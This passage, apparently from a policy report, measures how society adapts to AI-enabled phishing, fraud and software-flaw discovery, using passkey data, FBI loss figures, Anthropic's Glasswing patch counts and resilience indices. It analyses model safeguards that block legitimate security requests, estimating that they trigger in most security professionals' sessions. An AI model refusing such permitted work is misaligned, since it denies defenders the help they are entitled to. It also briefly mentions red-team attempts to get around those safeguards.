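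Real failures are not independent. An employee who reports a message quickly can help the security team delete it from everyone else's inbox, which lowers the chance of a second failure. A well-chosen topic, such as vacation rules, can fool many people at once. These effects change the exact numbers, but a low click rate is still weak evidence that a large organization is safe.

The table also suggests that AI personalization matters most in small companies when an attacker needs only one failure. Raising the failure rate from 4 to 10 percent, roughly the difference in the 2026 trial, hardly changes the chance of at least one failure in a company of 500, but raises it from 56 to 88 percent in a company of 20. For criminals who make money from each victim separately, the expected number of failures matters more, and it becomes two and a half times as large in companies of any size.

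Since some people will click, a good defense has to limit the damage. BIFOLD (2026), the Berlin research institute behind the 2026 trial, recommends planning for attackers to eventually take over some accounts. Companies can split up their networks and restrict what each account can reach. They can also make accounts much harder to take over.

### Why a passkey fails on a fake website

A one-time code gives limited protection against phishing. The victim types a password and a six-digit code into a fake page, and the criminal's software enters both on the real site a few seconds later. The real site accepts the login because both are correct.

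A passkey replaces the password with a secret that the user never sees or types. It can be stored on a phone or computer, or on a security key, which is a small physical device. Logging in works as follows:

1. When the user sets up the passkey, the device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that website. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays secret.
2. At each login, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
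3. The browser checks the address of the page and lets the device use only a passkey that belongs to that address.
4. The user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint. The device signs the challenge, together with the address the browser has recorded, and the website checks the signature against the public key.

Suppose a message leads a customer to a perfect copy of a bank's website at a slightly different address. The device has no passkey for that address, so the login fails even if the message and the website completely convince the customer. Forwarding a challenge from the real bank doesn't help the criminal either, because the browser won't use the bank's passkey on another site.

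A passkey protects only the login. Malicious software on the customer's computer may be able to steal an open session afterward, and the passkey does not stop the customer from sending money to a criminal.

### Support, enrollment and use

Passkey coverage can mean the share of accounts that could have a passkey, the share that have one, or the share of sign-ins that use one. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) collected all three figures from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and PayPal. FIDO is the industry body that develops the passkey standards, and these companies are among its members. The *Passkey Index* reported that, on average, 93 percent of the companies' accounts could have a passkey, 36 percent had one, and 26 percent of sign-ins used one. A regulator who saw only the first figure could wrongly conclude that the transition to passkeys was almost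 complete.

These numbers are probably favorable, since the nine companies had offered passkeys for one to three years and volunteered their data. More recent data from Dashlane (2026), which sells a password manager, also shows limited use, with passkeys accounting for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that passkey logins doubled in Dashlane's data, so use is growing quickly from a low level. That data may also overstate use among the general public, since people who install a password manager may care more about security than the average user.

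Surveys give higher numbers because they count people instead of logins. A polling firm questioned 11,000 adults in ten countries for FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), and 75 percent said they had enabled a passkey on at least one account. Someone with one passkey and 50 passwords counts toward the 75 percent. Forty-nine percent said they used passkeys regularly when they could. The survey covered only people in those ten countries who regularly log in to online services, though Shamas (2026), FIDO's marketing chief, described the 49 percent as nearly half the world's population.

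The same gap exists in workplaces. FIDO also surveyed 1,400 decision-makers at organizations with at least 500 employees, and 68 percent said they were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff. But only 30 percent of organizations use passkeys as their main staff login, while 57 percent rely mainly on passwords or another method open to phishing, according to a summary by Descope (2026), which sells login software. Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, reports a survey of security professionals in which 87 percent knew about passkeys but 43 percent still logged in to work with a password. The companies behind the survey, Yubico and Okta, sell alternatives to passwords.

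Governments also tend to announce support for passkeys first. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a passkey option for more than 23 million users of the UK's login for public services. Its effect on phishing depends on how many of them switch and whether their old login still works.

### The weakest way into an account

An account with a passkey often still accepts a password. A fake website can claim that passkeys are unavailable and ask for the password and a code instead. If the real site accepts those, the criminal gets in without defeating the passkey. Account recovery can also bypass the passkey if a criminal can reset the login by getting into the owner's email or by telling a help desk a convincing story.

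Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts and 900 of them have passkeys, but 800 of those also accept a password and a texted code. Only 100 accounts, or 10 percent, are protected from ordinary phishing. If the help desk will reset any account after a phone call, an attacker who knows this can target all 1,000 by phone.

For a regulator, the most useful measure of coverage would therefore be the share of accounts on which every way to gain access, including account recovery, resists phishing. None of the published enrollment figures measures this. The closest may be from FIDO Alliance's (2026) workforce survey, which found that 82 percent of organizations want staff to log in without any passwords, but only 28 percent say they have achieved it. Even those organizations may have a weak recovery process. Interviewed in Biometric Update's *With passkey sign-in secured, FIDO Alliance looks to frontier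 of digital credentials*, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, named account recovery as remaining work beyond sign-in.

To measure effectiveness under attack, testers could try to take over a random sample of accounts using fake login pages, requests to fall back to a password, and calls to the help desk, some with cloned voices. This would be more direct than counting clicks because it would show how often deceiving an employee leads to a stolen account.

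In May 2021 an executive order required US federal agencies to adopt multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password to log in. That can be a code, which criminals can forward. In January 2022 the Office of Management and Budget set a stricter requirement that agencies move their staff and contractors to phishing-resistant methods by the end of September 2024. Agencies also had to offer such a method to members of the public on systems that used multi-factor authentication.

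The last accounts at an agency can be hard to protect from phishing. Most federal employees can use a smart card, which resists phishing, but some seasonal workers at the Department of Agriculture could not get one. In November 2024, the department and the government's cybersecurity agency reported that about 40,000 people at the department were using logins based on FIDO's standards, which also resist phishing. This is progress for workers who might otherwise have kept using passwords. But a count of users doesn't show how many systems still accept a weaker login, so it can't establish that an agency is protected from phishing.

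### Why losses can rise while logins get safer

A criminal who can no longer break into an account can try to persuade its owner to send money. The owner logs in with a passkey, the bank correctly verifies it, and the money still goes to the criminal. AI may help criminals with this kind of fraud even more than with stealing passwords. Heiding and Lermen point out that language models can keep up a believable conversation for days or weeks, in many languages, before asking for money.

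Suppose a country loses $4 billion a year to account theft and $6 billion to payments that criminals trick victims into making. Better logins cut account theft to $1 billion, but criminals shift to tricking victims into paying, and those losses rise to $10 billion. Total losses rise from $10 billion to $11 billion even though the new logins worked as intended.

The losses that Americans report to the FBI fit this pattern but do not prove it. They rose 26 percent, from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025 (SecurityWeek, 2026). Complaints rose 17 percent to just over a million, so the average reported loss grew by about 7 percent. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists investment fraud as the largest category, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier, cost $3 billion, and fake technical support cost $2.1 billion.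 According to CyberScoop (2026), the money moved mainly through cryptocurrency in investment and support scams and through wire transfers in business email compromise.

Those three categories make up about two-thirds of all reported losses, and in many of these cases the victim sends the money. IC3's two categories for data breaches, which are closer to stolen logins, total about $1.7 billion. Even if better logins had prevented all of those losses, total losses would still have been 15 percent higher than in 2024. Passkeys would also prevent some business email compromise, because criminals sometimes send the request from a real mailbox they have taken over. But they would not stop a criminal who writes from a similar-looking address.

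Older people account for a large part of the increase. Americans aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion in 2025, about 60 percent more than the year before (AARP, 2026). One of the older volunteers who clicked in the 2025 trial, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. For losses like these, a regulator would learn more from how often banks stop or recover suspicious payments than from the share of customers with passkeys.

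Changes in what people report make the trend harder to read. In 2025 the FBI included a section on AI-related scams for the first time, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. The section covered 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, about 4 percent of all reported losses (Security Boulevard, *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List*, 2026). If these figures double next year, the cause could be more AI fraud, or more people recognizing and reporting it.

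Phishing complaints have fallen since 2023, while losses have risen. Heiding and colleagues cite FBI figures of around 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023. In 2025, phishing and spoofing made up nearly a fifth of just over a million complaints, or about 200,000. The drop could mean that fewer phishing messages reach people, that fewer people bother to report them, or that victims whose losses began with a phishing message now report investment fraud instead.

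Reports about data breaches are also hard to compare. Ho and colleagues cite a 2023 IBM study in which phishing was the most common cause of breaches, at 16 percent. Czybik and colleagues cite a report from the same year by Barracuda, which sells email security, that linked spear phishing alone to 66 percent of breaches. Spear phishing is only one kind of phishing, so the two reports must differ in which breaches they include or in what they count as a cause. A regulator would need to apply one definition to the same organizations every year before treating a fall in such a percentage as evidence of better defenses.

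Better outcome data would be especially valuable for phishing because restrictions on the newest closed models are unlikely to explain low losses. Attackers can already use open-weight models, as Czybik and colleagues did. Banks could separately report money lost when a criminal logs in and money lost when the real customer makes the payment. If the first fell while the second rose, logins would have become safer, but society as a whole would not have caught up with AI-assisted fraud. That would be a poor basis for a downgrade, since a more persuasive model would mainly increase the second kind of loss.

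## Fixing software flaws found by AI

Phishing-resistant logins don't stop an attacker who gets in through a software flaw. Verizon's annual study of data breaches (2026) found that 31 percent started this way, and that software flaws had overtaken stolen logins for the first time in 19 years. To fix a flaw, someone has to find it, write a patch, and get the patch onto every affected machine. AI has made finding flaws much faster, and unusually detailed public records show how far patching has kept up.

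On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. It started Project Glasswing, which let about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software use the model on their own code first. This was a deliberate attempt to use an adaptation buffer. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Defenders had about five months from the April announcement, until roughly September, when an open-weight model that could build complete exploits appeared.

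### The count on May 22

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the first detailed figures. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Anthropic had also run the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteer maintainers. For these projects it published a count at each stage of checking:

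| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model, any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

About 62 percent of the assessed flaws were both real and serious. Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate depends on the assessed flaws being typical. If the reviewers began with the most alarming ones, the true number is lower.

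Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14 percent). The 530 include 175 unchecked reports that Anthropic sent straight to maintainers, so they are not a subset of the 1,094 confirmed flaws. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were recent, and by convention maintainers have 90 days before the finder publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count probably missed some patches. Many maintainers were also overloaded, partly by a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out most of the slow cases, since only 75 flaws had been patched.

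Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests patches, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public model. The open-source figures may make the Glasswing program look less effective than it was, because Anthropic did not publish a total for patches by its partners. But those figures cover code that much of the internet relies on.

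### How the fixed share depends on the denominator

By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source code. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 that it sent without the firms' review. Maintainers had patched 629. In May, the dashboard had shown 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches, according to figures copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list.

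Between those dates, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, made a more critical count. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The September analysis used Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed, which was less than 1 percent of the 26,153 suspected flaws at that point. The share looks very different when measured against other totals:

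| Date | Flaws fixed | Measured against | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 75 | 530 high or critical flaws reported | 14% |
| May 22 | 97 | 1,596 flaws reported, any severity | 6.1% |
| September | 202 | 26,153 suspected flaws | 0.8% |
| September | 202 | 2,736 ledger entries | 7.4% |
| September | 202 | 2,298 flaws reported and not withdrawn or duplicate | 8.8% |
| November 2 | 629 | 37,966 suspected flaws | 1.7% |
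| November 2 | 629 | 5,087 flaws reported | 12.4% |

Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the share of reported flaws they have fixed is the fairer measure of their work. The share of suspected flaws they have fixed is closer to what matters for an attacker with a similar model, who could find the same flaws without a report. But suspected flaws include false alarms and duplicates, so this share understates progress. A regulator would want the share of real, serious flaws that maintainers have fixed, but nobody can calculate that until people have assessed many more of the suspected flaws.

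Garrity also disputes how serious the flaws are. Of the flaws in the ledger that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. This roughly matches the May assessment, in which reviewers confirmed 62 percent of the model's high and critical ratings. A count that relies on the model's ratings therefore exaggerates both the danger and the backlog of urgent work.

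The totals did not match either, with 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in September and 202 in its ledger. Garrity suspects that nobody had reviewed the records carefully. The ledger also had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made Garrity question Anthropic's claim that over 91 percent of reviewed findings were real. Part of that disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a "true positive" can be a duplicate or a flaw the maintainer does not intend to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, counts more strictly. Of five findings the curl project received, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real security flaw.

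Anthropic has since removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so three of its November totals, including the number of flaws reported, were lower than in October. The later figures are more reliable, but changes from month to month partly reflect these corrections.

### Why the backlog can grow while patching improves

The backlog is the number of flaws found minus the number fixed:

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + flaws found − flaws fixed

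In May, the backlog of unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported was 1,596 − 97 = 1,499. By November, the company had reported 3,491 more and maintainers had patched 532 more, so the backlog was 1,499 + 3,491 − 532 = 4,458. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog nearly tripled. A regulator who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that defenders were catching up.

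Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 21 of these flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws. They will probably speed up, because many of the reports are recent and AI tools increasingly write the patches. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* calculated in June that Anthropic, at its pace until then, would need about 2.4 years just to report all the suspected flaws to maintainers. Long delays also waste effort, since other people find the same flaws in the meantime. By September, the ledger included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

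Anthropic's reports are a small part of the total workload. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) collects reports from across the industry. The number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found.

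It is unclear whether the flood of flaws found by AI will continue. In early November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that it had peaked. Days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Both could be right if the most carefully maintained projects, such as Linux, are running out of easily found flaws while power companies and hospitals have barely started looking.

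### From released patch to installed patch

A patch protects a server only after someone installs it. Suppose a flaw affects a million servers, maintainers release a patch two weeks after learning of the flaw, and half the servers have the patch six weeks after that. A dashboard would count the flaw as fixed after two weeks, but 500,000 servers would still be exposed after eight. Anthropic notes on its dashboard that the fix for a flaw counted as patched may not be widely installed.

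Releasing a patch can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers can learn from it that a flaw exists. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, and organizations take far longer than that to install a fix.

The best-known figures on how organizations install fixes come from Verizon's 2026 report, which covers more than 13,000 organizations and a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Organizations should fix these flaws first, so they probably take longer to fix less urgent ones.

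The data end in October 2025, before Mythos existed, so AI-driven discovery of this kind did not cause the decline. Defenders were already falling behind when the buffer began. Verizon's analysts blame the growing number of flaws, saying there are "often too many vulnerabilities and not enough time" (quoted by CyberScoop).

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from the security company Qualys, which supplied some of the data. Qualys counts instances, each of which is one flaw on one machine. Instances linked to the government list grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations closed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to closure held steady at 9 days. But 35 percent of instances were still open four weeks after the flaw was added to the list, up from 27 percent in 2024. Over the four years, the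 number open at that point rose from 31 million to 184 million.

Qualys's 9-day median is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Qualys counts each machine separately while Verizon waits until an organization has fixed the flaw everywhere. Neither median measures how many machines remain exposed. An organization that patches half its machines in a week and never patches the other half has a good record on speed, but an attacker can still get in. The number of unfixed instances after a fixed period is a better measure of coverage, especially if machines that attackers can reach over the internet are counted separately.

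Abbasi concludes that only automated patching can close the gap. Qualys sells automated patching products, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data support the narrower point that more human effort has not been enough. In 2025, organizations patched 30 percent more instances before the flaw reached the government list, but the share patched that early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 percent because the total number of instances grew faster.

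On June 10, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allowed them to postpone work on low-risk ones (CISA, 2026). It gave AI's effect on attackers' speed as one reason. Agencies have to consider whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it would give them. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws, according to HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by December 7, 2026.

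Setting priorities makes sense because attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. Cisco's research arm, Cisco Talos (2026), counted about 3,700 flaws with a severity score of 9 or more out of 10. A widely used forecasting model gave 95 percent of them less than a 5 percent chance of exploitation. Private companies are making a similar shift. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) quotes an Accenture security executive who says clients at first mainly wanted to patch faster but now mostly want to rethink which flaws they fix. Progress varies a lot between organizations. Some experts Alspach interviewed also warn that attackers may combine flaws that look minor individually.

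CISA's order could produce the kind of measurement a regulator needs, which is the share of urgent flaws that agencies fix on every affected system within three days. However, the order binds only federal agencies, so a good result would not show that hospitals or small businesses had caught up.

### When the patch causes the outage

Fast patching is also risky, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Organizations normally test patches first, and a three-day deadline leaves little time for that. Suppose each patch has a 1 percent chance of causing an outage. A company that installs 10 patches a month has about a 10 percent chance of at least one outage. If it has to install 50, the chance rises to about 39 percent, even if it tests each patch as carefully as before.

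Outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes failures within one week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The aviation failure grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.

The evidence that hurried security patches caused an outage is strongest for the NSA. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, prompting urgent calls to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that its network went down during scheduled routine maintenance.

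The other cases are weaker. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, but did not say whether the fix was for security. It said AI did not cause the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Hendrix and Faler take the outages as a sign that the rush to patch is breaking things, which is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show it for most of them. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime.

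For a regulator, outages caused by patching are a downside of adaptation. If hospitals halved their patching time but had to shut down their systems twice as often, patients might be no safer. Organizations could report failed updates alongside their patching speed, so that nobody earns a good score by skipping tests.

### Few AI-discovered flaws exploited so far

Exploitation data look better than the patching figures. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) identified 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help. VulnCheck had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws published in that half-year. With only 14 cases, the true rate for flaws like these could be between about 0.7 and 2.2 percent. Of the 126 published flaws that Garrity attributed to Project Glasswing, attackers had exploited one.

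Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45 percent in six months. One explanation is resilience, since AI helped defenders find the newly published flaws and maintainers had patches ready for many of them when the details became public. But the number of exploited flaws could also stay steady without better defenses. Criminals may need only a few good ways into popular software, and may ignore new flaws while the old ones still work. The share of published flaws that attackers exploit would then fall simply because people publish more flaws.

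Delay could also explain much of the low rate. Among the flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in early 2026, the median time from publication to exploitation was 80 days. Many of the AI-discovered flaws had been public for less time than that when Garrity counted them. If all 1,061 had been public for exactly 80 days, and the same median applied, about half of the eventual cases would still be to come and the final rate would be about 2.6 percent. Cisco Talos found that, halfway through 2026, 46 percent of the flaws attackers were exploiting dated from 2025 or earlier. VulnCheck's median was 120 days in 2025, so exploitation seems to be getting faster, although a surge of new flaws would also lower the median.

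A third problem is that an exploited flaw enters the data only if somebody notices the attack. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real flaws, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 newly listed flaws on them, only 12 of which were on the US government's list. The data on AI-discovered flaws also cover only published ones. If an attacker uses a similar model to find one of the tens of thousands of candidates that maintainers haven't fixed, the victim may never learn how the attacker got in, and nobody would record the flaw as AI-discovered.

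The data also end in June, when only selected organizations had the full capability and no comparable open-weight model was available, so limited access may partly explain the low rate. Garrity concludes that the danger has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", which is a fair reading of the first half of 2026, but acknowledges that exploitation is often discovered late.

A regulator could learn more by following the same 1,061 flaws over time. If attackers had still exploited only 1 or 2 percent of them a year after the open-weight release, delay would be a much less likely explanation for the low rate. The regulator would also need investigations of a random sample of breaches to check how many involved unpublished flaws.

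### What Anthropic required before widening access

Anthropic widened access in stages. On June 2 it added about 150 organizations to Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare providers. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but its safeguards detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic later temporarily suspended access to both models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and planned to give vetted security teams more access. Fable 5.2 and Mythos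 5.2 followed in November.

Anthropic made general release conditional on stronger model safeguards. In May, it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and on June 2 it repeated that it had yet to develop them. By June 9, it considered its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reported that some security experts doubted the safeguards were sufficient.

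None of these announcements between May and August set a target for patching. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its latest public count, from May, was 75 of 530 serious flaws patched. The release was consistent with the company's stated condition, because the safeguards were supposed to block the dangerous abilities even if maintainers had fixed nothing. But it isn't an example of a downgrade based on better defenses. Anthropic used the buffer to help defenders, but decided when to end each stage based mainly on its own product.

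### What the restrictions cost defenders

Security work and attacks often begin with the same question, such as whether a piece of code has an exploitable flaw, so safeguards that block one tend to block the other. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would catch some harmless requests and said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and would pass some legitimate security work to the weaker model.

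An average over all users is a poor measure of the burden on security professionals. If they account for 20 of every 1,000 sessions, and the safeguards trigger in 16 of those and in 24 of the other 980, the overall rate is 4 percent, but the rate for security professionals is 80 percent. A useful measure would cover only legitimate security work and include how much longer a task took or how many flaws the weaker model missed.

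Access limits also leave out most defenders. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, at most about 0.1 percent of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic estimated would need the most advanced tools. But many people depend on the members' software, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people. Those left out could still use public models, which can find many flaws but are worse at finding the hardest ones.

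The benefit of the restrictions depends on how far ahead Mythos was. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but he gives no comparison to support this. He also complains that "almost none" of the dangerous flaws had patches and that Anthropic asked people to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published more in its ledger, but it still withholds the details of many flaws so that attackers can't use them before a patch is ready.

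Epoch AI reached a more mixed conclusion in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. If that is right, attackers and defenders could already find many of the same flaws with public models, and the restrictions mainly gave people more time to install patches by delaying easy exploitation.

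A company could make patching a condition for further access. For example, it could keep its safeguards against hacking until maintainers had fixed 80 percent of the serious flaws reported more than 90 days earlier, and most internet-facing machines had installed those fixes. Counting only older reports would avoid penalizing maintainers for a recent surge. But the company can't make volunteers work faster, and defenders would have to wait for better tools while attackers switched to open-weight models. This condition would be easier to justify for removing the safeguards altogether than for releasing a model that still has them.

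## Country-level resilience scores

Patching speed, passkey use and DNA screening each describe a single defense, but a regulator might prefer one assessment of how well a whole country could withstand the misuse of AI. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose a way to produce one in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. The framework (SCAF) brings together many indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things like resilience that can't be measured directly. The four researchers were at Oxford, GitHub, Microsoft and the UK's AI Security Institute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites SCAF in support of helping institutions recover from disruptions.

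### Vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity

SCAF sorts its indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm. Coping capacity covers the resources for responding to a shock and recovering from it in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe. The paper gives sample indicators for two kinds of risk:

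| | Cyber risk | Chemical and biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health; hospital capacity; population density; presence of terrorist groups; available weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Incident tracking and response; number of security professionals; patch adoption rates | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medical supplies; specialist training for medics and first responders |
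| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists; security standards; protection of critical infrastructure | Screening of DNA orders; threat monitoring; equipment standards; citizen preparedness |

National income, the quality of the state, and democracy and peace count toward vulnerability for both risks.

Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the groups overlap. For example, hospital beds count toward vulnerability but also help a country cope. The team considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing, but decided this would be too hard to measure. The groups also don't correspond to the terms of expected harm. Better adaptive capacity could mean fewer attempts, a lower chance of success or less damage, so a regulator can't tell from a higher score how much expected harm has fallen.

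Gandhi and colleagues suggest that if a country is resilient to cyber risks, an AI system with some offensive cyber capabilities "may not attract the same risk prioritisation". If resilience is low, a developer might choose different tests or make the model refuse more requests. This is close to a rule for lowering a risk's priority, but they don't specify how resilient a country must be, how far the priority can fall, or what would raise it again. They describe SCAF as a preliminary input to broader risk assessment.

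A rule of this kind would also have to deal with attacks across borders. Suppose a company loosened a model's refusals in Australia because Australian networks were well defended. Someone with an Australian account could then use the model to attack a hospital in a country with much weaker defenses. For a capability that works over the internet, the resilience of the victims' countries matters more than that of the country where the company sells the model.

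### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. The cyber results were mixed. Australia was in the top tier of an international cybersecurity index, and 70 percent of businesses said they took preventive measures. But only 15 percent of government entities met the required security practices in 2024. About 30 percent of businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an average of 20 percent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

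The results for chemical and biological risk were mixed too. Australia scored 100 out of 100 for real-time disease surveillance, but it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. Two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held training for chemical or biological incidents in the previous year.

Some of the most useful data were missing. The framework lists patch adoption rates and the number of chemical and biological specialists as indicators, but the Australian results include neither. The team found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail beyond its overall score. It used Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for the number of security professionals, although most of those developers presumably don't work in security. One entry for the national response plan was a B-minus from the AI model Claude.

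Other data were old. Many of the health figures came from the 2021 edition of the Global Health Security Index, or GHS Index, which rates how well countries are prepared for epidemics and other biological threats. According to its publisher, NTI (2021), the research for that edition ran from August 2020 to June 2021. The figures were at least four years old when the SCAF paper came out, a long time compared with an adaptation buffer of three to seven months.

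Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They intended the trial to reveal practical difficulties, and the main one was that they had no baseline for judging whether a result was good enough. They also listed things Australia might improve, including medical stockpiles, screening of DNA orders and the government's own cybersecurity.

### Rankings and the baseline problem

Many of the sources for the Australian trial were rankings. A ranking shows which countries are ahead, but not whether any of them is safe enough. In the GHS Index, for example, Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of dual-use research (research that could also help someone cause harm). It scored 50 out of 100, against a global average of 2.6. According to the index, Australia also does not require suppliers to screen synthetic DNA before selling it.

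A country can move up a ranking while its score falls. Australia ranked fourth in the index's first edition with 75.5 points, according to figures in Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2021), *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*. Two years later, it ranked second with 71.1. Some questions had changed, but the 2021 edition recalculated the 2019 category scores, and their average of 73.2 is still higher than 71.1.

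The index publishes absolute scores, and they are low. The Center for Health Security's *2021 Global Health Security Index finds all countries remain dangerously unprepared* gives an average of 38.9 out of 100. No country scored above 75.9 or reached the top tier. These scores don't solve the baseline problem either, because nobody has shown that a score of 80 would be enough to contain a given outbreak.

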